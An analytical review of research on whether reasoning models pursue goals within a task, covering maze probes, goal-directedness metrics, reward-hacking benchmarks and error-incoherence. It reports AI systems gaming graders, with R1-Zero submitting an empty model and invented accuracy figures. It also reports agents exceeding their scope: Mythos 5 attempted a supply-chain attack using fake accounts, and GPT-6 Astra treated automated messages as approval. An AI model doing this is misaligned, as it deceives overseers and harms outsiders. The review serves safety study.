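A model that searches must evaluate its options, but it doesn't have to predict what they lead to. In the Countdown puzzle, a model might keep 5 − 3 because it predicts that a 2 will help it reach the target of 24, or because such moves often appear in worked solutions. Both are search, since an evaluation decides which candidate is kept. But the model selects the move for its consequences only in the first case, and a consequentialist optimiser has to select moves that way.

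### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential definition of an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, and the person who designed it did the optimising.

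Training is also an optimiser, because it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. The network it produces may or may not search, and if it does, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which training rewards a model for reaching doors, and every door is red. The model may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. We can tell which it learned only by testing it in a maze where the doors are blue and something else is red.

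Applying this definition requires knowing what happens inside the model, which researchers can't yet read reliably. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a behavioural alternative. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If a model turns left because the exit is on the left, it should turn right when the exit moves to the right. A model can pass this test without searching at all. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that concern them.

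The phrase "within a task" limits the claim to outcomes that a model pursues while working on a task, such as passing a test or reaching a square. The prompt can supply the goal, which can disappear when the task ends. A model could be an optimiser in this sense every time someone uses it and still have no goal that carries over from one conversation to the next.

### Foresight without look-ahead

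Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row models chose their moves by looking one step ahead. This doesn't show that they weren't aiming to win, because a one-step choice can be as good as a full search if the evaluation is accurate enough. Let V\*(s) be the best final result that a player can still secure from state s. Then

best move = the move that leads to the state with the largest V\*

Apart from ties, this rule picks the same moves as a search of the whole tree, because V\* already contains the values that the search would compute. In the earlier toy tree, the myopic rule chose move A because the direct evaluation gave A 5 points and B 3. An evaluation that had learned to predict the score after the opponent's best reply would give A 1 point and B 2, so the same rule would choose B.

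No one can calculate V\* exactly for most problems, but a model can learn to approximate it in training. An experienced chess player may see that a position is lost without working out how. Most of a model's foresight could come from judgements like this, and its text would show only their results.

The judgement could itself involve a search. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a network that searches a tree of predicted states in its activations while it estimates the value of an action. Its designers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar one. A model could therefore appear myopic even though it searches several steps ahead internally.

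A model could also rely on estimates stored during training, without searching. The difference appears when the situation changes. If someone moves a wall in a maze, a stored estimate of the distance to the exit may be wrong until further training corrects it. A search over the new layout can find the right route without that training. Psychologists test animals for habits in a similar way. They make a reward worthless, for instance by feeding the animal until it is full, and see whether it still presses the lever that earned it.

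### Three changes to a task

To test a reasoning model this way, an experimenter records its plan and actions on a task, then changes one thing about the task and runs the model again.

| Change | If the model selects actions for their outcomes | If it follows a learned routine | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the situation but change the goal | Its plan and actions turn to the new goal | It heads for the old goal, or for something that usually accompanies a goal | A routine such as "move towards the marked square" also follows the new goal |
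| Block the planned route | It finds another route to the same result | It repeats the blocked step or stops | The other route may be too hard for the model |
| Offer a shortcut that satisfies the score but not the intention | It takes the shortcut if it aims at the score, and otherwise does the intended work | It takes shortcuts that resemble ones that paid off in training | Safety training can suppress the shortcut, whatever the model aims at |

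The experimenter should compare the written plan with the actions. If the model writes the new goal in its plan but still walks to the old one, the plan isn't controlling the behaviour. If the actions change but the written plan doesn't, the model is probably selecting its actions in its activations.

### Moving the goal in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a full map of a grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers compared its moves with the best moves, which they found with a search algorithm. Swapping the start and the goal, or rotating or reflecting the grid, didn't significantly affect the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on routes that suited one layout.

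They also added a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key first. The model reached the goal in all 100 attempts, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The key is useful only for opening the door, so the model appears to have fetched it for that purpose.

But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association can't explain much of the model's success with the locked door, where it fetched the key every time.

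A wrong move can also be sensible if the model has misread the grid. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often aiming at the goal with a poor idea of where things were. But the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid usually lead towards the goal, so even a random move would often be right on an inaccurate reconstruction. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves were right on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%).

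Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards. For longer sequences, the probe was more accurate before the reasoning than after it. Even then, it predicted five moves in a row correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

A rough route may therefore exist in the activations before the model writes anything, while the text mainly determines the next step. This would fit a model whose written choices look short-sighted but draw on some foresight. However, a probe could beat random guessing by predicting that the model will keep going straight. Changing the activations directly altered the model's actions only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so it's unclear whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

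### Effort and setbacks

A model can fail a goal test because it lacks the ability, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. The model can measure blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm, but it builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 3 cm.

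In tasks like this one, the models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained some error. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. After measuring each of five blocks once, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, which would have been a better plan, but it started building instead.

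Some models coped well with setbacks. In one task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all their measured ability. In another task, the tower fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the other tasks, which suggests that persistence is a fairly stable property of a model.

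A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks goals, because the model may be pursuing one that the experimenter didn't set, such as finishing quickly, which training often rewards. The main gap in the study by Everitt and colleagues is that it left out reasoning models, which frequently invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The models it did test could write some reasoning before each action.

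### Shortcuts that satisfy the score

Tasks with flawed scoring give a sharper test, because the rewarded result can differ from the intended one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs and building a data-processing program. Each task had an honest solution and a weakness the model could exploit, and the prompt did not mention evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

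In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its work and saw that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file for the model, along with invented but plausible accuracy figures. In its trace, it described this decision as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The decision is hard to explain unless R1-Zero predicted what the checker would accept.

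About 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale in the trace. A missing rationale doesn't show that the model had no aim, because the model may leave the exploit out of its text. *Is It Thinking or Cheating* (2025) calls this implicit reward hacking, where the trace gives a plausible derivation that hides the shortcut.

DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had mostly learned from examples, exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of cases. If the rates cover all 180 tasks per model in Thaman's design, DeepSeek-V3 produced about 1 exploit and R1-Zero about 25. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling exploit rates from different benchmarks, because the rates depend on details such as whether a model can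 inspect the tests.

Thaman also removed some of the weaknesses. Exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file that belonged to the grader. Without access to that file, it reached the same result by doing the work honestly, as a model that aims at completing the task should.

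Newer models still look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, removed every copy of the solutions from the environment, then gave several recent coding models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each. Nearly all the models searched for a copy anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. They typically started searching after an honest attempt had stalled, and often tried less obvious places when they found nothing in the first ones.

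Gui calls this a learned shortcut, though it looks like rerouting towards a goal. If the models could find answers in their training environments, looking for them would have earned reward, and training would have reinforced the habit. The similarity of the models' methods supports this explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that when training on science questions rewards only the final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, so training could make the practice more common even if the model has no representation of the score.

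*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent the outcome. In its training environment, models visibly exploited the grader only once they also showed a measurable grasp of how to do so. A habit wouldn't need that knowledge, but the same training could have produced both without the habit depending on the knowledge.

One way to test whether a model looks for an existing solution to raise its score or out of habit would be to leave the solution in place but tell the model that copying it earns nothing. A model that selects actions for their predicted score should then stop looking, while one acting out of habit would continue. Gui's experiment couldn't test this because the models had no information from which to predict that their search would fail.

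### Measuring how consistent the errors are

A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of unrelated blunders. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

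error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of these measures, but squared error gives a similar pattern and is easier to calculate by hand.

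Suppose A is the right answer and B is wrong, and we represent choosing A as (1, 0) and choosing B as (0, 1). A model that always picks B has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks each answer half the time has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5). Its squared error averages 1, its bias² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

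| What the model chooses | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D equally often, never A | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last two rows show how far the measure departs from the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model that is usually right and always makes the same mistake when wrong scores 0.9, while one that is never right and spreads its answers over three wrong options scores 0.33. When there is one wrong option, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy.

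Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason about or required more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They divided each model's attempts into those with more and less reasoning than its median for that question. Errors were considerably more incoherent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. Incoherence can differ at the same accuracy because correct answers can be spread differently over the questions. A model that is always right on one question and always picks the same wrong answer on another has an accuracy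 of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0. If it's right half the time on each, its accuracy is still 50%, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a smaller, opposite effect. It raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone can't explain the main result. A model may write an unusually long trace because it has run into difficulty, whereas a larger budget gives it more room to correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think better backtracking may explain the benefit. They checked whether incoherence was related to how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", but found no clear relationship on the science questions, and on the general knowledge questions more "Wait"s were associated with more incoherence.

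Incoherence didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

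### Whether inconsistent errors rule out a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. Their measurements don't establish this, because a system can pursue one goal and still fail in many ways. Suppose a model always heads for the same square in a maze but occasionally misreads a wall. Its failures will leave it in different wrong places, so most of its error will be variance even though its goal never changes. Longer mazes give it more chances to misread a wall, so a goal-directed model's errors could become more incoherent as tasks get longer.

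An occasional exploit can also count as variance. If a model games the same test in 10% of its attempts and otherwise solves the problem, its average behaviour is close to the intended behaviour, as in the third row of the table. Low variance also doesn't prove that a model has a goal. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter on that post adds that the best strategy in some games is to play unpredictably, so the measure could count good play as noise.

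RobertM's main objection is that the paper defines "incoherent" technically but relies on the word's ordinary meaning when it draws conclusions about future AI. Members of the research team replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accepting that the word had caused confusion and that their blog post overstated some implications. They revised the post to clarify that they had measured only the composition of errors. But they defended the link with task length as "extremely robust", and argued that a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. In a separate exchange with a commenter, RobertM wrote that such a model could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

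One commenter partly defends the paper, arguing that if models were becoming very good at achieving the wrong goals, their failures should become consistent, so varied failures are some evidence against this. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak here because most of the tasks gave a model little reason to pursue anything except the right answer. The safety questions are a better test. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. However, they chose this example because it had one of the highest variances, and what a model says about disconnection may differ from what it would do.

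The result about reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The spread of answers would then depend partly on the questions. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, since more options would still look plausible in the longer attempts.

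*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors could also come from a model losing track of its goal over a long text. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model makes its decision. If that corrects the errors, the model was able to pursue the goal but had lost track of it. If the errors remain as varied as before, a forgotten goal is less likely to be the cause, and researchers would have to look for a lack of skill or a conflict between goals.

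## What each reading implies for risk within a single task

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can use software tools as well as write, to make a program's tests pass. Three of the 40 tests fail because the program can't handle today's date, 29 February. The agent can edit any file, run the tests any number of times and reach other computers on the company's network. It could repair the date calculation, which is what the company wants. It could also delete the three tests, or set back the clock on a server that other programs share.

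### The argument about short episodes

The agent can choose the clock without having any goal that outlasts the task. A model with no lasting goals might still optimise strongly until the tests pass, and do harm if the objective is wrong and the means are available. Only some of this argument's premises depend on genuine search.

| Premise | In the test-suite task | Does it depend on genuine search? |
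|---|---|---|
| The task supplies an objective | All 40 tests should pass | No |
| Reaching the objective can differ from what the user wants | The tests can pass while the program is still wrong | No |
| The means of doing harm are available | The agent can reach the shared server | No |
| The model finds effective methods, including new ones | It works out that changing the clock would help | Yes for new methods, no for familiar ones |
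| More thinking makes the model more effective | With more time, it gets past obstacles that had stopped it | Mostly, though extra text can also help it remember or calculate |
| Nothing makes the model reject harmful methods | It disregards the other programs that use the clock | No, since a search can leave harm out of its evaluation and a habit may involve no evaluation |

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the argument with a story about an ordinary text model that has no wants, no memory and no plans longer than a single run. A user asks how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program, only because that is a good answer. The program would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The user doesn't run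 it. In the post's scenario, if someone did, copies of the model might add error handling, record their results and shut down less organised copies, until the whole system was optimising hard for paperclips.

The first half of the story is easy to believe, and today's agents run code themselves, so a cautious user may no longer review an answer before it takes effect. The second half is speculative, since every step needs code that works in a setting the model can't observe. The imagined system also does search, because it generates ideas, tries them and keeps what works. The story therefore suggests that search can arise from parts that don't search individually, but not that strong optimisation is possible without search. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objects that agency and optimisation power are not independent on any reasonable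 definition of the two.

The test-suite agent already works in a loop of this kind. It edits the program, runs the tests and uses the result to decide what to do next. Even if the agent never compares two options in its trace or activations, the tests evaluate each edit, so the agent and the tests together can search.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the view of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. They argue that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour and to pursue the wrong goals. Their claim is about systems that substantially surpass people in every capacity, so we can't infer from it whether a current reasoning model optimises within one trace.

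### If the text is the search

On this reading, the agent writes down possible fixes, evaluates them and chooses one. More thinking then gives more optimisation of whatever the evaluation measures. Suppose the agent asks only whether the tests would pass, and stops at the first candidate that would succeed. Let h be the chance that a candidate is an honest repair that works, and c the chance that it is a harmful shortcut that works. If the agent considers up to k independent candidates:

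P(it ends with a shortcut) = c / (h + c) × (1 − (1 − h − c)^k)

The fraction is the share of working candidates that are shortcuts, and the rest is the chance of finding any working candidate. Some invented numbers show how the difficulty of the task matters:

| Task | h | c | Shortcut with up to 10 candidates | Shortcut with up to 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy repair | 5% | 1% | 7.7% | 16.7% |
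| Hard repair | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 81.0% |

On the easy task, most of the extra thinking leads to honest repairs, and the risk levels off at one in six. On the hard task, the agent is much more likely to find a shortcut before an honest repair. Gui's coding models similarly looked for existing solutions mostly on the hardest tasks.

The danger depends on what the evaluation leaves out. If an agent also rejected every candidate that would disrupt other programs, thinking for longer would make it more likely to find an honest repair and would add little risk. But an agent that looks only one step ahead, as Chen and colleagues' models did in four-in-a-row, could do harm through poor foresight rather than indifference. It might see that changing the clock makes the tests pass but miss that it also breaks the company's payroll.

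The advantage of this reading is that someone who checks the trace should find the plan to change the clock before the agent carries it out. Studies of faithfulness test whether a trace gives the real reasons for an answer, many by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish faithfulness about hints from the faithfulness of reasoning in general. The difference matters here because a trace can omit a hint and still contain the whole plan.

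*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints. It used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer has to be yes. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200. In one trace it compared hemispheres, and in another it argued that comparing places on different continents makes no sense.

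Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no. By this measure, 13.49% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, but only 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.04% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with reasoning switched on. These low rates are encouraging, but such short questions require no plan, and the measure misses any false reason that doesn't produce contradictory answers. They also acknowledge that changing the wording may change which facts a model recalls, and that this could look like rationalisation.

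### When the plan is readable but the reasons are bad

The evidence from a long task is less reassuring. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the task's scope that affected real people and organisations.

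In the most serious run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The case closely fits the argument about short episodes because the objective came from the task and the means were available.

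Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested whether the attack depended on the model believing that the maintainer was simulated. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the attack.

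After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven tested models frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

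Järviniemi and colleagues print a trace in which the model discusses how to carry out the attack, so a reader could have seen the plan. Its reasons for thinking the attack was acceptable were much less reliable. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

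The result fits a search that gives harm little weight and adds excuses afterwards, but it also fits a trained routine of pursuing any promising attack. The researchers suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. In the test-suite example, the agent might say, if asked, that nobody should change a shared clock, and then change it. Anyone reading its trace should therefore give the intended action more weight than the explanation of why it is harmless.

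GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in simulated tasks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned about the scope of the task and then attacked targets outside it. It often asked for permission and treated an automated message as approval. It attacked less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model's awareness of being in a simulation may partly explain this behaviour.

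### If the search is in the activations

If the search happens in the activations, the risk of shortcuts is the same, but the reader can no longer see the candidates. The agent may compare a repair with a clock change internally and write only about the one it chose. Performative reasoning would make this worse, because the text might appear to weigh the repair after the agent had already decided to change the clock. The length of the trace would also be a poor measure of how much the agent had considered.

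*Would this change your answer?* (2026) documents milder cases of this kind, including traces that omit important parts of a decision and actions that a reader could not predict from the trace. The paper also tested interpretability tools, which try to examine a model's activations directly, on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

A model can hide only so much in this way. Huginn could solve few school mathematics problems without written steps, and most current models probably also need text for a plan that depends on many intermediate results. An agent also has to send commands to its tools, so a record of those commands would show that it had reached the server even if the trace never mentioned the clock. But the record may come too late to prevent the harm, and it wouldn't show what the agent was about to do next.

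### If the text prompts retrieval

An agent that relies on retrieval finds a method because the method resembles something from training. More thinking gives the agent more chances to recall a useful method, but it can't recall one that wasn't in training. In the formula above, c would be zero for any truly new shortcut, however many candidates the agent considered.

This limit may not reduce the risk much, because public code contains many examples of disabled tests, altered clocks and special cases written to satisfy a check. Supply-chain attacks are also a known technique, so Mythos 5 didn't have to invent the idea. If Kambhampati is right that models combine pieces of reasoning from training, the available methods also include new combinations of those pieces.

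On this reading, developers could reduce the risk by removing dangerous methods from the training data, which would help less against a model that can work them out. Risk would also depend on how familiar the model was with the setting. An agent could be quite dangerous in a common programming language with well-known weaknesses and nearly harmless in an unusual one, even if the task were equally hard in both.

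### If the text is a learned style

On this reading, the length of a trace has little effect on risk. The agent might write "Wait, let me consider the side effects" and delete the tests anyway, because the sentence has no influence on the action. Limiting the length of its traces would save money but wouldn't make the agent safer.

If the reasoning is not genuine planning, the danger comes from habits that training rewarded. If deleting a failing test earned a reward in training, the agent may do it whenever a test fails, even when the test protects something important. Such a habit can cause serious damage without any foresight, since a single command can erase a database. But it should be easier to catch in advance than a harmful plan, because an agent with a strong habit will repeat it across many similar evaluations.

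Even if the text of a chain of thought only imitates deliberation, optimisation may still happen elsewhere in the system. For example, an agent can still make 200 edits and run the tests after each one. In that case, the number of edits is a better measure of the optimisation than the length of the chain of thought.

### Whether the mechanism matters

A company whose tests have disappeared may not care which reading is right. Some definitions of an agent, such as Kenton and colleagues', rely on behaviour alone, which *Unsuccessful agents* notes is common in the literature. Some safeguards also work whatever the mechanism. For example, an agent that can't reach the shared server can't change the clock, whether it is searching or acting from habit. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly call for test environments in which a model couldn't do harm even if it tried.

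Knowing the mechanism helps to predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. Suppose the company first tests two agents that can edit only the date calculation. One searches for ways to make tests pass, and the other has learned to repair date calculations. Both make the same repair. When the company gives them access to the server, only the first is likely to discover that it can make the tests pass by changing the clock. *Unsuccessful agents* makes the related point that a system can be an agent even in an environment that prevents it from achieving anything.

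*Agents are dangerous* argues that general-purpose search can optimise over anything in the system's model of the world, so its scope is much wider than the training tasks. It also says the consequences are very unclear for a system with only an approximate agent structure, and a reasoning model may well be such a system.

| Change to the test-suite task | The text is the search | The search is in the activations | The text prompts retrieval | The text is a learned style |
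|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trace ten times as long | More repairs and shortcuts come within reach | Some gain, if the extra tokens give the model more room to compute | Better odds of recalling a known method | Much the same edit after more text |
| Make the test files read-only | It looks for another way to pass | It finds another way, perhaps without discussing it | It tries another familiar method | It repeats the blocked edit or stops |
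| Use an unfamiliar programming language | It works more slowly but can learn from failed attempts | It copes if the problem is small enough | It does much worse | Its habits may not fit the new setting |

These are tendencies, and any of them could fail for other reasons. For example, Tong and colleagues' models sometimes did worse on long problems when they wrote out a search.

The company should test the agent on all three changes, as someone who cares only about behaviour would say, and the results would also help to identify the mechanism. But testing can't cover everything. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. And no one can test a thinking budget that is still too expensive to run. The more the agent's future work differs from its tests, the more predicting its behaviour depends on an account of how it makes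 choices.

### Accidents and gamed grades

Hägele and colleagues expect scattered failures that look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Some incidents look like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

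Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, gave a much darker assessment at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems "pursuing goals" making the important decisions when people can't stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". He puts it at about 10% for the next year alone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but gave that figure as a private citizen.

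Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'* the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the Mythos 5 attack, in which the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle". In the test-suite task, the agent is graded on getting the failing tests to pass, and a colleague who refuses it access to the server would be the obstacle.

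Christiano disagrees with Hägele and colleagues about whether an AI's failures are scattered or work toward a common end. They don't disagree about whether anyone intends the harm, since Christiano himself expects deaths from "an AI accident". Mythos 5 went outside its task in only about a fifth of its runs, so Hägele and colleagues' measure could count much of that behaviour as variance. Within the worst run, however, the malicious code and the fake accounts served the same end.

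A takeover would require more than one harmful episode, so either a system's goals would have to outlast its task or many episodes would have to combine. An incident at the AI company Hugging Face shows that episodes can combine on a small scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack over several days through a shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that there were roughly 700 agents and that they pursued goals none could have achieved alone. This is still very far from a takeover. Christiano's forecast also depends heavily on his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow.

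The company could improve its grading by adding hidden tests and checking that every other program on the server still works. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. How long such fixes last depends partly on the mechanism. If the agent deletes tests out of habit, a grader that stops rewarding deletion in training should gradually weaken the habit. If the agent searches for anything that earns a pass, each improvement removes some shortcuts, but a stronger search may find the ones that remain.
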